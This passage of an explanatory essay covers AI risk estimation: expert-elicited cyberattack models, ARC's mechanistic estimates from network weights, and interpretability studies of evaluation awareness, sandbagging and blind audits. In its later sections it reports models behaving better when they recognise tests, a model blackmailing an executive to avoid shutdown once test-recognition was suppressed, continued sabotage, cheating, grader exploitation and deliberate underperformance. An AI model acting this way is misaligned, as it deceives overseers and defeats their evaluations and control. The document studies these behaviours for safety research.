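Murray and colleagues turned each answer into a probability distribution so that the result would reflect the experts' uncertainty. For probabilities they used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, and for quantities such as the number of attackers they used beta distributions rescaled to lie between a low and a high limit. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. The repetitions produced a range of results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the same steps for AI risks in general.

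Drawing all the values from one expert at a time matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one input may be pessimistic about all of them. If each of four inputs could be off by a factor of two in either direction, independent errors combine to a factor of about four, but errors in the same direction combine to a factor of 16. Mixing the experts' answers freely would let their biases cancel and make the simulated range too narrow.

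For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model that played five different specialists. On the one attack that both the experts and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, so the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the model's. It is hard to say which were closer to the truth.

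Seven of the nine models gave a higher risk with late-2025 AI than without AI, and two gave a lower one. The language model's reasoning for the lower estimates was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the decrease to how it expressed uncertainty. It often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same. For example, if an attack usually costs $1 million but one in ten costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million, so an estimate based only on the usual case leaves out most of the expected harm.

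Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions without further validation. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as choosing which defence to work on first. I think this is right, because an error that multiplies every scenario's estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts about models of this kind. One of their main criticisms is that most of these models assume that their factors are independent, which they consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling these correlations takes a lot of work because experts would have to estimate them too, and five factors have ten pairwise correlations while ten factors have 45. Murray and colleagues deal with part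 of the problem by making many factors depend on the same benchmark, so that a more capable AI model improves them together. Whether their model accounts for any remaining correlation depends on whether the experts really answered the conditional question.

Nobody can model every way of causing harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. This is less clear for the cyberattack models. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers their estimates, but they also assume that defenders don't respond and that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities, which raises them. We can't tell from the models' structure alone which effect is larger.

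The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, so the models can't be checked against past records the way insurers check flood models. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying each input to see how much the result changes. This shows which inputs matter, but a model can pass the check and still be wrong. The alternative is to compare at least some of the factors with tests that cover longer stretches of the process. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the method of Murray and colleagues to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, it calibrates the model partly with results from cyber ranges, simulated networks where testers can watch an attack from start to finish. For biological weapons, it finds the evidence too thin to set even a minimum figure.

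### A simulated attack with 32 steps

One of these ranges comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The range simulates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. In its April 2026 evaluation, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

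If all 32 steps are equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies a success rate of about 97.6% per step. The simple chain calculation then predicts that it should finish 46% of its attempts. It finished 30%, but with only ten attempts, the difference could be chance.

For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a 22% chance of finishing, but it had never finished. That could be bad luck, but we would also expect it if a few steps are much harder than the rest, because a model that always gets stuck at the same step can have a respectable average and no chance of completing the attack. The average number of steps rose by about 38% from one model to the other, while completions rose from none to three in ten. A developer tracking only completions would have had no warning of this, and could easily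 have underestimated the effect of completing a few more steps by looking only at the average.

The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are end-to-end evidence about attacking an undefended network. In a calculation like that of Murray and colleagues, they help estimate only one of the four factors, the chance of success, and probably overstate it for well-defended targets.

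### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the most direct comparison between parts and whole is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 novices to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. Some had AI models, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the full sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

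Benchmark scores at the time would have led many people to expect a different result. Open Philanthropy noted in its call for benchmarks that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 69.7% for experts with PhDs, and that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had matched or beaten humans in two of five categories of a benchmark on biology research skills. If a novice's main problem is a lack of expert knowledge, a model that answers questions better than an expert should help a great deal.

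One explanation is that the novices were limited mainly by their manual skill and their ability to notice when something had gone wrong. A novice with internet access can already look up much of the rest, so in the five-step example, the models' help would be like perfecting a step that already had a 90% chance of success. Another possibility is that the models knew the answers but the novices didn't ask the right questions, or couldn't tell good advice from bad. In that case, the benchmarks would measure the models' knowledge accurately but be misleading about what people can do with the models.

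The trial may also have been too small to detect a real benefit. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two almost equal. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from about a fifth to nearly three. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

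Hong and colleagues got somewhat more information from the individual tasks because more people completed them. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even some harm. If the effect is real, though, it is important, because making each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed makes success on all three about 2.7 times as likely. That is just within the range that the completion rates allow, so the two results are consistent.

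The other obvious objection is that the trial used models from mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the trial is weak evidence of what novices could do with today's. As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out. Reliably detecting a doubling from the same starting rate would take more than 600 novices, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial could use fewer if its main result were progress through the individual tasks, but someone would again have to work out what that progress means for the whole.

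## Can a network's behaviour be calculated from its weights?

Testers need experiments to find out how likely each step of an attack is. A neural network's weights, however, specify each of its operations exactly, so in principle a developer could use them to calculate, without running the network, how often it produces a given output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to turn this into a practical method.

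ARC wants to estimate the probability that a model produces a catastrophic output, which can be expressed as an average. Suppose a detector returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The probability of catastrophe is the detector's average result over all the inputs the model might receive. Researchers usually estimate this by sampling, which means running the model on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the detector's results. This works only if the inputs tried are representative of the rest. A mechanistic estimate is instead deduced from the network's weights and structure.

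### Three conditions and a shared trigger

A simple example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how much structure can help. Someone studies the detector and finds that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. They also study the model and its inputs, and find that the conditions are independent and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then

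10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total. (That gives only a rough figure, since a million runs will contain no case of a one-in-a-million condition 37% of the time. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error in the product would be about 17%, and the total would still be tiny compared with 10¹⁸.)

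The calculation depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger, perhaps a particular phrase, that makes all three hold at once. The probability of catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the calculated figure. Measuring each condition more carefully would hardly help to find this common-cause failure, because the trigger raises each condition's probability by only 0.1%, and detecting a difference that small would take at least a trillion runs. Direct sampling needs far fewer runs. By the 3/n rule, three billion runs without a catastrophe would rule out a trigger this common with 95% confidence.

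So the figure of 10⁻¹⁸ is only as reliable as the evidence for independence. Even a one in a million chance that the analyst overlooked such a trigger would add 10⁻¹⁵ to the estimate, a thousand times the calculated figure. The evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the model and its inputs, as it does in ARC's example. Three million runs in which two of the conditions never occurred together would provide almost no evidence, because those runs had only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger.

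### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour already seen. The rule applies to a network's outputs, to each of its components, and to anything calculated from the network.

The same researcher illustrates the rule with prime numbers. Each whole number from 1 to 2³⁰, a little over a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it scores −1. Suppose a sample of 1,000 numbers has 520 pluses and 480 minuses, a surplus of 40. Sampling estimates the average score for the whole range by dividing 40 by 1,000, which gives 0.04.

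The mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the scores are +1 about half the time and unrelated to one another, which puts the average at zero. Under that argument, the 1,000 results give no information about the other billion scores, so we divide 40 by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004. If the argument is right, the typical error of this estimate is about 0.00003, compared with 0.03 for sampling.

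Mathematicians have proved the half-and-half part of the argument but not the independence part. If 52% of all the numbers scored +1, sampling would reveal it after a few thousand checks, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until somebody supplied the reason. ARC's researchers think there is always a reason, and they call this the no-coincidence principle. On this view, if a system behaves in a way that a simple argument makes very unlikely, some structure in the system explains the behaviour, and that structure can be used to make a better estimate.

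### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure.

To write this in symbols, let θ be the network's weights and M(c, x) its output. The input has two parts, a context c and the rest of the input x, and the aim is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. G is the estimator, π is the explanation, and ε sets the accuracy. Sampling with 1/ε² runs (10,000 runs for ε = 0.01) has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π, such that for every ε:

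time(G) ≤ constant × time(M) / ε²

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

length(π) ≤ constant × length(θ)

E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The top line limits G to about the time that sampling would take, and the middle line requires its average squared error to be no worse than sampling's. Finally, G must be mechanistic. Nobody can write that requirement as a formula yet, so nobody can strictly prove or refute the general principle. ARC thinks its judgement of what counts as mechanistic is clear enough to guide research.

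The context prevents the explanation, π, from simply storing the answer. If the estimator had to estimate only one average, say 0.42, π could consist of that number and the estimator could copy it. But π has to work for contexts chosen at random, so storing answers would require one for every possible context. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many to list within the permitted length. Unlike in most interpretability research, the explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person. It could be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

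ARC's argument for the principle uses a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but about 10,000 samples would show that it is 0.49. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. If the explanation includes this correlation, the estimator can correct for it. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit returns 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but if the explanation includes which ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. With time for only 512 checks, it would be only slightly more accurate than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains in trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

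Developers can use an explanation only if they can find it, so ARC has a stronger version of the conjecture, in which a second algorithm tracks the training process and builds the explanation as training proceeds. This algorithm would take about as long to run as training itself, roughly doubling the compute required.

The conjecture would also matter outside safety testing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that if it is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game.

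### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's most developed method, cumulant propagation, works on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and replaces any negative sum with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Cumulant propagation takes a description of the whole distribution of inputs and updates it at each layer, whereas sampling runs inputs through the layers one at a time.

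The description consists of cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution's shape. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

We can calculate the average output of a small network by hand. Suppose it has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sums in its first layer are 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 (0.36 + 0.64), and their covariance is 0 (0.48 − 0.48). The network then replaces negative sums with zero, which raises each mean to 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and lowers each variance to about 0.34. The output is twice the first result minus the second, so its mean is 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40.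 Estimating this mean by averaging 10,000 runs on random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.013.

That answer is exact, but the calculation becomes approximate with another layer. Suppose the network also replaces negative values of this output with zero. The output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 1.70, so if it were normally distributed, the new mean would be 0.74. The true value is 0.65, because the output is made from two numbers that can't be negative and so isn't normally distributed. Correcting for skewness, the third-order cumulant, lowers the estimate to 0.72, and higher-order cumulants can reduce the error further.

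The calculation is easier for wide networks, because a sum of hundreds of weakly related terms has a distribution close to normal. The higher cumulants are then small, so the calculation can stop at some maximum order K. Wu and colleagues find that in a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. For n = 256, this is the error expected from sampling with about 65,000 runs if K is 2, or 17 million if K is 3, ignoring constants that depend on the network's depth.

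The method needed adjustments as well as a truncated series. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as a network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not. An approximation that is harmless for covariances therefore causes an error in variances that persists as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues calculate the variances separately to avoid this. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

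### How well it works on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights, which every network has before training. The method uses a particular network's weights to estimate that network's average output, rather than the average output of random networks in general.

For a network of width n and a given error ε, the method's running time is provably proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so the method is faster by a factor of n. The proof holds the number of layers fixed, requires a small enough error, and covers only networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU, whereas the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256 with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and it sometimes needed less than 1/100 of the computation for the same error. With two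 hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold.

Wu and colleagues had to run each network on about 17 billion random inputs to check the estimates, so the evidence that the calculation works still comes from sampling. They also measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because its researchers did not seriously try to optimise the code for hardware.

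The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in the four-layer networks with a threshold that returns 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability, p. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With N runs, the typical error of sampling is about 1/√(Np) times p. When p is below 1/N, this error is larger than p, so a guess of zero would be more accurate.

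For a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which here is 100 times smaller than 1/N, an estimate from N sampling runs is typically off by ten times the true value. The mechanistic estimate was off by less than 30%, and sampling would need over 1,000 times as many runs to match it. The mechanistic method was more accurate than sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

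Researchers were trying to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a network's weights before this method existed. In work from 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods on small language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that project, reports that white-box methods beat naive sampling. ARC then moved to random networks, which are simple enough to support a theory.

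The rare events in the random networks are easier to estimate than the ones that matter for safety. They are large values in the tail of a nearly normal distribution, and low-order cumulants describe such tails well. A trigger that affects one input in a billion would hardly change any neuron's mean or variance, so a calculation that keeps only low-order cumulants would probably miss it.

### Deeper networks

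The approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. With eight hidden layers, sampling outperformed the method once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If the error grows that fast, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width makes it 512 times larger for K = 3. The method would still outperform sampling on a wide enough network of any fixed depth, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling when the depth keeps growing.

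The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outside contestants to improve on its estimates for random networks, initially with eight layers (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The next phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The last phase, with a deadline of 17 October 2026, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). Contestants could use sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

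At least one contestant did well by combining the two. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that is 75% covariance propagation (cumulant propagation that stops at second order) and 25% sampling. The contestant reports an error 24.85% below the baseline. Simple theory suggests that such a gain is plausible. If the two methods' errors are unrelated and sampling's squared error is three times as large, the best weights are 75% and 25%, and the blend's squared error is 25% lower than that of covariance propagation alone. This doesn't refute ARC's expectation, since a better mechanistic method may exist, but it is a reason to keep sampling for deep networks for now.

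### Networks that have learned something

Training is a more serious obstacle than depth. Cumulant propagation keeps the low-order cumulants because they matter most in a random network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects particular high-order cumulants to become much more important in a trained network. The network might, for instance, do something special only when ten specific neurons are active together. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ sets of ten, so the estimator can't track them all and would need advice about which to track. ARC hopes to update this advice with every step of training, but doesn't yet have a rule for doing so. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update rule would be the inductive step.

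The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network ARC studied in this family has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. Its decision depends on the sign of a weighted difference between the two numbers, with different weights in different regions of the input space. ARC's researchers compared the weights region by region and showed that the network can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. They calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

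They also have a stricter test of whether they fully understand a network, called surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, how many coincidences an explanation has to check or leaves unexplained. For the 10-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in four regions adds 4. In two more regions the coefficients match to 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds another 22. The total is about 40 bits, plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training needed to find these weights. An explanation that merely listed a large network's behaviour case by case would fail this test, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

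A 32-parameter network for lists of three numbers is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers think they more or less understand it, and by exploiting approximate symmetries they estimated its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. A 432-parameter network for lists of ten is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they have not yet been able to use what they learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

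Little seems to have changed since then. Christiano (2026) announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was coming back to lead the organisation, and wrote in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". One commenter replied, claiming to have solved the 432-parameter network. The code is private, and the evidence is an AI-written summary that reports a calculated accuracy of 0.953019 and exactly the same figure from sampling. Measuring the accuracy that precisely would take more than 100 billion samples, so an exact match suggests that both numbers came from the same runs. No mechanistic estimate that beats sampling on a larger trained network appears to have come out since May 2026. The closest result is the partial progress ARC reported in 2025 on two-layer networks in which training adjusts only the second layer.

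### Doubts about the programme

David Matolcsi, who has worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published a critique called *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* before most of this work. ARC responds that the critique doesn't cover much of what ARC now considers central. This is fair, but new results on random networks don't by themselves resolve doubts about trained ones.

A more general objection is that a network's weights could be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code except what the program does with its inputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, reading them would reveal no more than running the network. ARC's answer is to observe training and record each piece of structure as it forms. That may work for a developer with its own model, but it wouldn't help an outside tester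 who receives only the finished weights.

The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and there is no formula for what people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to use samples to learn about the inputs, but not to judge the model. Training has optimised the model to look good, possibly enough to fool its testers, while nothing has optimised people's ordinary questions that way. The distinction is reasonable for ordinary users but weaker for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures. ARC admits that it has spent little time on this problem.

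Another commenter on Christiano's post doubts that weights contain the relevant information. The commenter argues that whether an action serves somebody's intentions depends on what they wanted and on the circumstances, and that neither is a fact about the network. Christiano had already explained, in a reply to someone else, how the method could work without recognising intentions. People would use it to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and that estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. He concedes that this fails if the model can hide the evidence from an investigation.

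Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

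## What has looking inside models added to safety assessments?

Researchers can't yet use a trained language model's weights to calculate how often it will misbehave, but a partial look inside may show that a test result is misleading. The main concern is that a model may recognize that it is being tested, which it can do without mentioning the test in its output. Signs of this recognition can still appear in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

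### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a simple formula that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, made one for test awareness from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. If a(x) stands for a layer's activations at the end of text x, the probe is

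v = average of [a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

score(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

The score measures how far the activations of a new text lie in the direction v. A low score means the activations look more like those of the evaluator prompts.

Heidari and colleagues tried this on ordinary chat messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. In each of six open models, activations at the best layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, better than a random direction did. The activations therefore correlate with the kind of text, but this doesn't show that the model uses the difference. The difference may not even be about testing, because benchmark questions and chat messages also differ in topic and style.

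To build a probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by training a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces whole sentences instead. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, a second copy turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for closely matching the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't directly reward it for being true, so it is best treated as a hypothesis about what the model represents.

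An intervention tests whether a representation affects behaviour. In activation steering, researchers replace the activation a(x) with a(x) + αc while the model is running, where c is the probe's direction scaled to the usual size of the activations and α sets the strength. If the behaviour changes, the representation may be the cause, but a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty answers at some strengths. The usual control is an equally large push in a random direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering a small Llama model along a test-awareness direction changed its results on three tasks, and that matched random pushes reproduced none of the effects.

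A random control doesn't establish what the direction represents. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased a model's test awareness about as much as features related to scheming. Someone who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that test awareness was a sign of scheming.

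### How often models recognise a test

Heidari and colleagues also had the six models answer 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark, three times each, and used another language model to judge whether the answers showed test awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The judge's scores barely correlated with the probe's, never above 0.19.

That figure overstates the disagreement. Only about 5% of answers from Qwen3-32B, the model with the highest correlation, scored above zero. With so few, even a probe that ranked the answers perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.39. Comparing the probe with a random direction, which reached 0.13, is more informative. The probe therefore provides very little information about whether this model will mention a test.

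Tools that read models' activations usually find more recognition of tests than the models express. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on Anthropic's use of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text, in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In ten of them, the descriptions indicated test recognition more than 5% of the time, while the model's stated recognition was near zero in most. In one evaluation, the model refused to blackmail an engineer and gave ethical reasons, while the descriptions included "safety evaluation context".

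More recent figures are higher. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model). An AI investigator with interpretability tools studied transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects test awareness to a specific choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the awareness changed the behaviour, or by how much.

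For a rough estimate, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, recognises 43% of them as tests, and always behaves well in those. Its misbehaviour rate in the tests it doesn't recognise is then 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If those tests resemble real use, the rate in real use is less than twice the measured rate. If the model recognised 95% of the tests, the rate in real use would be 20 times the measured rate. If it recognised every test of some kind, such as staged blackmail scenarios, a perfect score on them would be almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

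How often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to how well it can recognise one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which checked whether the model would sabotage safety research. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of ordinary runs. But when the institute showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was which, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7.

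The institute also started models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. This may be a large improvement, but the institute says it can't rule out that Opus 5 recognised the test and changed its behaviour without saying so.

### What happens when researchers suppress the recognition

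Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of test awareness, then repeated their automated behavioural audits and tests of deception, sycophancy, biology knowledge and harmful actions by agents. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model), and had limited effects on other evaluations.

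The obvious reading is that Opus 4.6 would be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Another is that checking whether it is being tested helps the model detect suspicious requests. It would then run the same check on a real attacker's request, and suppressing that check would remove a useful defence. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which reading is right. One way would be to suppress the same representations during realistic misuse attempts that the model doesn't take for tests. If cooperation with misuse rises there too, that would support the second reading.

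Steering also reduced Opus 4.6's statements about being tested more than it reduced the model's unspoken recognition of tests. If much of that recognition survived, the measured change in behaviour is probably smaller than it would be if the recognition were fully removed.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that suppressing test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview increased deception more than it had in recent earlier models. For Claude Sonnet 5, however, Anthropic found that internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use but that test awareness had "only modest behavioral effects".

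The most striking example is research that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026 on verbalizable representations, which are internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the average internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. This let them list the concepts active at a given moment, even if the model never mentions them. *The Test That Knows It Is a Test*, a commentary on the paper, describes a check on whether these patterns affect the model's output. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was continuing a Spanish text, it kept writing fluent Spanish, but when they made the same swap while asking it for a famous author in the text's language, its answer changed.

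Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to a blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*. The model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is hiding an affair. Sonnet 4.5 had never blackmailed the executive in this test, but patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it began to answer. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it blackmailed the executive in some runs. Repeating the original test any number of times would still have produced zero failures.

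This shows that the original score depended partly on the model recognizing that the scenario was fictional. It doesn't give a rate for real use, because a model that can't represent "fictional" is itself unusual, and few real situations resemble the test.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, steering two other models to suppress test awareness did not raise their self-preservation scores. The researchers could not steer Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a low self-preservation score but mentioned tests in 42.6% of its answers, so they couldn't tell whether it scored low only because it recognised the test.

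Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of test awareness without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it covers one environment, but it measures the effect that cheema found missing from the system card. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), prompts of this kind changed a specially trained model's behaviour more than steering did.

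Convincing a model that it is *not* in a test is harder. In the same experiment, telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation worked well, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A more suspicious model might take either statement as a sign of a test, whereas steering doesn't depend on the model believing what it reads.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden problem and another group tries to find it. Unlike most real assessments, a blind audit has a known right answer.

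In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

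*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites this result as a success for interpretability, but the evidence is weaker than that because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. A team with the data might have succeeded just by searching it for suspicious documents. Only one team had restricted access, so the effect of access also can't be separated from the team's skill.

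*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that could raise suspicion. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, the blue team of investigators classified one of the five correctly. Coin tosses would do this badly or worse about 19% of the time, so it isn't clear that the blue team was worse than chance. The probes picked out one of the sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues consider them more promising than the purely behavioural methods. But the probes also raised false alarms on the harmless models, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them.

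In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This is the check described earlier for upper bounds on ability, and it doesn't require understanding the network's computations. It also improved some harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

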